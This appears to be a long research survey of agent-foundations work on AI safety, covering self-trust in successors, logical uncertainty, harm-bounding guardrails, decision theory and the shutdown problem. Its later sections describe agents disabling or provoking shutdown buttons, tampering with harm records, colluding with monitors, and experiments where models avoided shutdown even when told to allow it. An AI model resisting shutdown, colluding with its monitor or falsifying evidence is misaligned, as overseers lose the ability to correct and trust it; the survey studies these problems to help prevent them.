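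In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of what the advisers said. He wrote that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that MIRI had no intention of building one out of theorem provers. He also agreed that people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he rejected the suggested shortcuts, because MIRI had tried a modular design and found that it didn't help, and he thought finite chains left the underlying problem unsolved.

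The finite chain looks more practical than Soares allows. A theory with a trillion levels takes hardly more space to write down than one with a thousand, and an agent that rewrote itself every second would need more than 30,000 years to use up the trillion levels. His objection is stronger as a point about theory, because the best mathematical model of careful reasoning is missing something if it can't be used to explain why an agent should trust a copy of itself.

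### Other kinds of trust

Some researchers have looked for what is missing by changing the kind of trust the agent needs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces the claim that a proven statement is true with the claim that it is "assertible", and uses this to let each agent justify the next. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that hold consistent beliefs but don't always know what they know. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic, which suggests that the obstacle comes from how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled the agent, not from self-trust itself. But the logic suits people better than it suits the controller, which can always check a proof it has found and so knows that it has one. The logic also gives the controller no reason to think the successor is safe.

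Another possible solution is to use probabilities. The controller needs □S(a) → S(a) as a theorem only because it requires certainty. If it accepted a high probability that whatever the successor proves is true, it could rely on evidence such as how often the conclusions of earlier proofs had turned out to be true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong made this observation in 2013 but didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper outlines basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of a decision theory developed partly at MIRI. The field remains small, and *Theory*, a catalogue of theoretical research on AI safety, lists only four papers on tiling agents.

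If an agent redesigns itself many times and is only probably right to trust each new version, the small chances of failure add up, as they do when its world model might be wrong at each step. People rarely face this problem because they don't repeatedly redesign their own minds. An agent that did would need either extremely reliable evidence at each step or a way to catch and correct mistakes later.

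### Does a problem in the ideal case matter?

The advisers thought that agents which rely on heuristics would avoid the obstacle. Soares replied that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work very well either. He also pointed out that these self-reference arguments are not specific to logic. The program `contrary` does the opposite of whatever `halts` predicts, so it defeats `halts` whether `halts` proves its answer or guesses.

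This shows that some limits on self-reference apply to heuristics too, but not that those limits matter much in practice. People can settle many individual cases of the halting problem, and an agent could likewise judge most of its successors well and fail only on a few contrived ones. Those failures would matter more if the agent searched a vast number of possible successors for the one that scores best, because the search might select a design that the agent's heuristics misjudge.

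Soares thought the real disagreement was about two of his other beliefs. One was that aligning a superintelligent agent would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other was that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The evidence so far is against the second belief, since the leading developers build systems whose reasoning nobody understands in this way. The first is still an open question, but it supports the search for a theory of reliable reasoning more than it supports logic in particular. Soares said MIRI used logic because it was mathematics' main tool for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". He wrote that MIRI would switch to better tools as they became available, and its researchers were already trying to build them from probability theory.

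## Can probability theory describe a reasoner with limited time?

MIRI's logic-based agents acted only on what they could prove, but no agent can prove which environment it is in, since a valve may stick or a sensor may read low. A guarantee about what an agent does in the world can therefore at best limit a probability, and whoever gives the guarantee has to say where the probabilities come from. Soares calls probability theory central to understanding rational agency, but the standard theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited time to think, which no agent has.

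### Solomonoff induction

Suppose an agent sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. It starts with a 10% weight on the hypothesis that every digit is 1 and a 90% weight on the hypothesis that the digits are tosses of a fair coin. At first, the agent gives a 1 a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. After ten 1s in a row, the weights are 0.1 × 1 and 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.0009, and the agent gives another 1 a probability of 99.6%.

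In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, the predictor is a weighted mixture. If hypothesis i has starting weight wᵢ and gives the string x a probability of μᵢ(x), the mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

and the probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). In the usual version, a hypothesis that takes a program of L bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely at the start.

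The guarantee holds because no term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢ μᵢ(x) for every i. Let a predictor's loss be −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a prediction of 50% gives a loss of one bit and a prediction of 25% gives a loss of two. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ), or L bits, however long the string is. Over a million predictions, its loss exceeds that of a 1,000-bit hypothesis by at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction on average.

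This holds for any string, whatever produced it, but it only compares the mixture with its own hypotheses. If they all predict badly, the mixture may too. To show that its predictions approach the true probabilities, one has to assume that a computable, possibly random, process generates the data. Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate. He also doubts that the preference for short programs matters, since both results need only that every hypothesis has some weight. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so different languages give different predictions.

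### Why no agent can run it

No computer, however fast, can run Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a program p predicts the next digit of any string. A second program can run p and, at each step, print a digit to which p gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting string is computable, but p never learns to predict it. So no program can learn every computable pattern, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise induction. The program `contrary` relies on the same trick.

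A program can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities by running more hypotheses for longer, but no program can tell in general how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg points out that an agent must eventually stop and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Defenders also respond to the worry that the probabilities depend on the choice of programming language by saying that the predictions converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this response conflicts with the appeal to approximations, because computable approximations don't always converge.

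The predictor is also separate from the world it predicts, as is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that uses a similar mixture to choose actions. Neither is computable, so a world containing either one would not be computable, and no hypothesis in the mixture would describe it. An agent like AIXI would have no true hypothesis about the machine it runs on, and might not foresee what would happen if it damaged that machine.

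It is unclear what success would mean for an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about. Soares imagines a program that simulates a universe, with one function left blank for the agent to fill. He wants to score how well the agent learns the rest of the program, but nobody has settled what counts as learning it or which universes to use for the test. One obvious repair is to let the mixture predict the agent's own actions along with its observations. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses it rigorously and gives both positive and negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hutter's framework to define an ideal embedded agent. This work still defines ideals and does not provide designs for a machine.

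### The trillionth digit of π

An agent that knows the rules of arithmetic knows enough to work out the trillionth decimal digit of π, but may not have had time to do so. Until it has, it seems reasonable for the agent to assign a probability of 10% to each digit from 0 to 9.

Probability theory doesn't allow an agent that is certain of the rules of arithmetic to be uncertain about a digit those rules determine. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. So if the rules imply that the digit is a 7, the agent must be certain that it is a 7, even if it hasn't had time to calculate the digit. The theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

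The betting argument for the laws of probability imposes the same requirement. Under this argument, a rational agent never accepts bets on which a bookmaker is certain to win. But a bookmaker who has already calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy a ticket from the agent for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and he is certain to gain 90 cents.

Safety researchers often have this kind of uncertainty. They may have all the parameters of a trained network and so be able to compute its output on any given input, but they can't do this for every input. The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments address one such question, what the network's average output is. In 2015 Soares wrote that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed yet, and a year later he and four colleagues at MIRI proposed one.

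### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner learns new theorems every day. On day n, for example, it might learn all the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. It then posts new prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices whenever anyone wants to trade.

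A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it can lose but no limit to what it can gain. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. It has risked only a fixed sum by the time the proof appears, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The bookmaker's single profit of 90 cents on π doesn't violate the criterion.

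Many properties follow, because a lasting flaw in the prices would let some trader exploit them. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle.

The market also learns patterns before the individual cases can be proved. A very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it may mean running the program for years. If the market kept pricing such sentences below 99 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect a profit of at least a cent and start again. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1 as n grows, long before anyone could have run the program on that input. A good theory of oversight would need this ability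 to learn how a program behaves faster than one can run it. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Prices can also be set for sentences that refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true and worth $1, but at 50 cents it is false and worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

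Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own consistency, but it doesn't rule out assigning that consistency a high probability. The market comes to assign a high probability to its axioms producing no contradiction within n symbols, for increasingly large n. It also gives its future beliefs more weight than its present ones, which is a form of the self-trust that proof-based agents lacked. But this self-trust concerns the accuracy of beliefs, so it doesn't show that a redesigned successor will act safely.

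### How the algorithm works, and why nobody can use it

The algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one firm. Traders further down the list get a smaller share. On day n, the algorithm looks at the firm's planned trades and searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. This is one example of why Garrabrant tells newcomers to study fixed point theorems. The firm's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

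Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner with limited time. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can efficiently exploit it. Ten others followed, which is good evidence that resistance to efficient exploitation captures something real about sound reasoning. No algorithm could have all 17, because some are incompatible with each other.

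They also call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute force, trying one list after another, and cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Even with a better algorithm, no program could name, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above any chosen level short of $1. Such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that for arithmetic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls logical induction a partial solution.

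### Sets of probabilities

A logical inductor handles facts that the agent hasn't had time to deduce. An embedded agent is also smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete hypothesis about it. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, works on this problem as part of her learning-theoretic agenda. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, describes the agenda as an attempt at a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. Such a theory would let researchers state the dangers and the proposed solutions precisely enough to prove things about them.

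Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. For example, an agent might observe a string in which every second digit is 0 and the rest come from a process too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis about all the digits. If all its hypotheses are wrong, the usual theorems don't guarantee that it will even learn about the zeros. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that every second digit is 0 and leave the rest open. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions with that property.

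The agent then chooses the action with the best expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. If offered an even bet of $1 on each digit, it bets on 0 at every second digit and wins. It declines to bet on the other digits because, whichever value it chose, it would lose under some distribution in the set.

The theorems are mostly about regret, which here means how far an agent falls short of a benchmark. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options. Each option has a set of distributions that the agent doesn't know at first, and an adversary picks a distribution from the set in every round. The benchmark is the average payoff the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

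In one special case, her bound on total regret over N rounds grows roughly as D²√N, where D is the number of dimensions of the problem. Earlier work had achieved D√N for that case. With D = 10, and ignoring constants, her bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after a million rounds, while the earlier bound guarantees it after 10,000. Her method covers many more problems, which partly explains the weaker bound.

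Kosoy left open the question of when a computer can run such algorithms efficiently and suggested extending them to reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues the work on bounds, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses efficiency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states its claim about reinforcement learning in its title.

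The worst case is useful only when the set of distributions is fairly small. If the set includes distributions on which every action leads to disaster, all the actions have the same worst-case score, and the agent has no reason to prefer one. A guarantee of low regret also protects people only if the payoffs measure what they care about.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar caution to harm. Its aim is a guardrail that blocks any action an AI proposes if the probability of harm could be too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true, and this is unknown. If one of the theories considered is true, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the true theory's estimate, whereas an average could be. Always using the highest estimate would block nearly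 every action, so the method also considers how plausible each theory is.

Let w be the starting weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's weight never falls below ηw, whatever data arrive. The reason is that 1 divided by this weight behaves like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/η is at most η. Whenever the weight stays above ηw,

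P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | i)] / (ηw)

because the true theory is one of those in the maximum, and dividing its product by its weight gives back its probability of harm.

For example, suppose ten theories each start with a weight of 10% and η is 5%, so ηw is 0.5%. The data then rule out seven.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
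| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 0.77%. The bound is 0.5% divided by 0.5%, or 100%, which is useless.

A second, better bound comes from ranking the theories from most to least plausible and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If α is less than ηw, then with probability at least 1 − η the true theory is always among those kept, and the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any of them gives. With α at 0.4%, theory C stays and the bound is 50%. If more data reduce C's weight to 0.3%, C drops out and the bound falls to 2%.

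Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent choosing among ten options with unknown average rewards. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. Across 10,000 runs, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed often if it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

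The method also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the evidence. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording first fails, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt, which ordinary learning from records couldn't do.

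Bengio's non-profit LawZero now uses a trained model as its verifier, so it faces one of the open problems in the 2024 paper. The model only estimates the probabilities in the theorem, and an agent may learn to find actions whose risk the model underestimates.

### The prior, the missing hypothesis and the next decision

Each of these bounds depends on the prior, the weights that the hypotheses start with, and critics can object to this. Sterkenburg notes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions of some kind, so avoiding an explicit prior wouldn't remove them. Other people can at least criticise an explicit prior.

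The effect of a bad prior differs greatly between theorems, though. If the truth starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 extra bits. The harm bound uses the weight itself, not its logarithm, so α has to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Data can still eliminate false theories when α is that small. If each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under a false theory, about 2,000 observations are enough. But no amount of data eliminates a theory that has agreed with the truth so far and predicts disaster from the next action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories of this kind may make the guardrail block harmless actions, and suggest having a human mentor demonstrate safe ones.

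A more serious possibility is that the truth isn't among the hypotheses. In the ε + δ bound, this is a false premise and counts towards δ. When the observations are independent, the weights move to the theories that predict the data best overall. Such a theory can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because the disaster has almost no effect on overall fit. Infra-Bayesianism reduces the problem, since a hypothesis about every second digit can be true even if the agent has no idea about the others. But at least one of its sets must still contain the truth. Bengio and colleagues also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, but list this as an open problem.

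Finally, a long-run guarantee may not constrain the next decision. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader could make only a finite profit in that time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff's approach, concedes that its predictions may be optimal only asymptotically, and recommends adding prior knowledge when there is little data. Solomonoff's 1,000-bit limit on total loss holds for data of any length, but all of that loss could fall on a single important prediction.

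The second harm bound avoids this objection because it covers every decision, including the first, but it makes the guardrail more cautious. In the experiment with exploding devices, the true theory was one of 1,024 with equal starting weights, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about one in 20,000. With α that small, the guardrail blocked almost everything the agent tried to do.

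## Does decision theory bear on safe design?

An agent with accurate probabilities still needs a rule for choosing among actions, and decision theory is the study of such rules. Most of it concerns how people choose or how a rational person should. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proposes a further branch, "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to choose and how to create agents that choose that way. His main example is an agent that lets people switch it off.

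### The utility theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
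- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, an observer can measure its utilities. For example, a delivery robot might rank an on-time parcel first, a late parcel second and a broken parcel last. The observer can set the utility of the on-time parcel at 1 and the broken parcel at 0. If the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a gamble with an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of broken, the late parcel has a utility of 0.8. When the safe route would make the parcel late, the robot will take a shortcut that might break it only if the chance of arriving on time and intact is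 above 80%.

Soares calls this the most expressive framework available for describing arbitrarily powerful agents, though he notes that some researchers expect to abandon it eventually. It is appealing because it requires no knowledge of how the agent works. An agent can usually get more of whatever its utility function rewards if nobody switches it off.

### Do capable agents have to obey the axioms?

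*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that agents which violate such axioms do badly by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a mushroom slice, pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, swaps that for onion, and swaps the onion for mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and one cent less. Similarly, a hospital that buys a $1 million transplant to save one life, but refuses $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred, could save more lives with the same money. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so people should expect it to look like a utility maximiser.

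*There are no coherence theorems* replies that no theorem has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms, and their theorem doesn't mention losses. The arguments about losses are separate, and they fail to establish completeness. The student can't rank law against music, even if the law job pays slightly more, so she might swap a $60,000 law offer for a music post and then swap that for a law job at $59,000, which is worse than what she had. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, this rule never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between music and the cheaper law job. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

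The argument for continuity also has a gap. An agent that would pay a cent to remove any risk of a catastrophe, however small, violates continuity, but no series of trades is certain to leave it worse off.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection, that the conclusion predicts very little. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A "force" is easier to defend than a theorem, because an agent that notices it is paying to end up back where it started has some reason to change, whatever the change leads to.

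Some evidence suggests that language models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. Larger models had more definite preferences, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models in four subject areas. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

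Noise alone does not explain the remaining choices. If a model had a single ranking and made random errors, and it picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely satisfy the axioms by its measures, but do worst on the related condition that a third option should not affect the choice between two others.

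All of this concerns models' answers to questions, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. A utility function therefore summarises current models' stated preferences fairly well but predicts their behaviour less reliably.

### Newcomb's problem

Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms needs to know how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action. Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here, and in Newcomb's problem their different interpretations lead to different choices.

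A predictor that is right 99% of the time has set out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that you take the action:

- Taking only the closed box yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
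- Taking both yields 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both always adds $1,000, so the theory recommends taking both.

People who reason causally end up poorer in this game. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that nobody can earn the reward once the boxes have been filled. Evidential reasoning does worse in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is evidence of cancer, so an evidential reasoner may quit, even though quitting doesn't change her genes.

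Perfect predictors are rare, but Soares points out that people routinely act on guesses about how others make decisions. Developers do something similar when they test a copy of an AI system and use the result to decide how much freedom to give the system.

### Agents that know their own code

Soares pointed out that a deterministic program produces exactly one action, so the question of what would happen if it did something else has no obvious meaning. He wrote that researchers had no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals, even for an agent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of its world.

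Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. A program that proves this statement first will take the $5, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem implies that such self-fulfilling proofs can exist.

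One repair is a rule that the program immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. A consistent theory then can't prove that the program leaves the $10. It also can't prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, because it already proves that taking the $10 yields $10, and the two results together would imply that the program leaves the $10. Soares calls one version of this solution "somewhat unsatisfactory".

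The problem arose in work on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others developed. An updateless agent chooses in advance how it will respond to every observation it might make, and doesn't reconsider when the observations come in. This helps in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where an agent is stranded in a desert and a driver who reads people well will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Causal and evidential reasoners would both see no point in paying once they were in town, so she leaves them in the desert. An updateless agent would pay, because paying is part of the policy that gets it rescued.

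But updateless agents can also lose money by being able to compute more. An agent fast enough to simulate the predictor in Newcomb's problem can work out what is in the closed box, and then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor foresees this, it puts nothing in the closed box, whereas a slower agent might have got the $1 million.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output that would give the best result. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor has in effect computed the same function. The gene in the smoking problem does not compute that function, so the paper recommends smoking. It also recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

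Several philosophers have criticised functional decision theory. William MacAskill's best-known objection, from 2019, also involves two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a deadly bomb in it if it expected you to choose the right. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box. Functional decision theory still recommends taking that box and dying, because someone with this policy nearly always finds the box empty and saves $100. Defenders reply that such a person would almost never see the bomb, but this doesn't help someone who does. Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar objection in 2018. In one of his cases, the theory recommends that a man have children who will make him miserable. His father followed the same theory when facing the same choice, so if it recommended against having children, the man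 might not exist, and he would rather exist.

MacAskill also asks when two physical processes compute the same function. A foreign calculator might work like ours but show a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It may be computing a different function, or the same function in a different notation, and its machinery alone doesn't determine which. This is the more serious objection for design, because a programmer would need a rule for which parts of the world depend on the agent's function.

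### Cooperation by proof

Some agents can also predict each other by reading each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so the usual conclusion is that both defect.

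One strategy for a program that can read its opponent's code is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this program IsMeBot and notes that it is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work if the opponent does the same, because the simulations would nest forever.

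FairBot, the standard solution, cooperates exactly if it finds a proof in a theory T that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why two FairBots cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If T proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. This follows from FairBot's code, so T proves □P → P.
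3. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem creates trust here, although it was an obstacle to trust in MIRI's work on successors. As long as T proves only true statements, no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it. FairBot also cooperates with differently written versions of itself if it can prove that they behave the same way. This line of work goes back to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop. According to Soares, a computer can work out what two proof-based agents will do without running their proof searches, in time that grows only with the square of the problem's size.

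Nobody can currently prove this sort of thing about a large neural network, but trained models may still respond to weaker evidence that they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models agree on a set of Newcomb-like questions. Such cooperation is welcome between two companies' negotiating agents, but it would be collusion between an AI system and its monitor.

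### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, look for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should do its job until the button is pressed, and any successors it builds should also obey the button.

Suppose an agent has a shutdown button and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will press it. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 4 if it shuts down after a press. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Disabling the button reduces its utility by 1 but lets it keep working, which yields 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, leaving the button alone yields 11.5 and pressing it yields 15, so the agent presses it. An agent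 that can't reach the button might do something alarming to make its operators press it.

If the designers added a penalty for tampering with the button, the agent would have a reason to search for ways to influence it that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think building a system that runs this search is already a mistake.

Setting the reward to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference therefore adjusts the reward after every action, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent shuts down when told to and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press, but this version has two faults.

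An agent adjusted in this way doesn't pass its obedience to the button on to the machines it programs. If it writes software for construction machines, for example, it won't spend even a minute making them obey. Disobedient machines would do harm only after a press, and the adjustment fully compensates the agent for whatever it expects to lose in that case.

The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, it values building the arm at 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis accused of "managing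 the news". This is the clearest case in which the dispute over Newcomb's problem affects a safety mechanism. They suggest that a better account of counterfactuals might fix this fault, but expect the fault with successors to be harder to fix.

### Would real agents resist?

Thornley proves more general theorems that don't assume the agent maximises utility. Under his conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it that way, and the more patient the agent, the more it will give up to do so.

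Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that what matters is the agent's preference after people ask it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Soares and colleagues, however, describe an agent that aims for everyone's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. They expect it to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

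Thorstad also examines experiments on whether models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that operators should give clear instructions with reasons, and that these results are poor evidence about the risk of catastrophe. That seems right for these tests, in which the models had a task to finish and little reason to think that stopping mattered. But Thorstad's conclusion doesn't apply to Thornley's theorems,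 which concern agents that have their own preferences about the shutdown button.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences might avoid the conflict. Thorstad describes a proposal by Thornley, developed by Cullen and colleagues, for agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins in an hour to five coins in an hour, but has no preference between either of these and any result that takes two hours. Indifference would not be enough, because adding one coin to the longer history would make an indifferent agent favour it. The hope is that an agent with no preference will have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

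The dispute over coherence therefore matters in practice. If every capable agent had to have complete preferences, training could not make this design last. *There are no coherence theorems* gives some reason to think training could.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button extends the game by delaying shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to collect as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing evenly between the lengths. The agents came close to the ideal on both measures. But an agent that chooses evenly still delays shutdown about half the time when it loses nothing by doing so.

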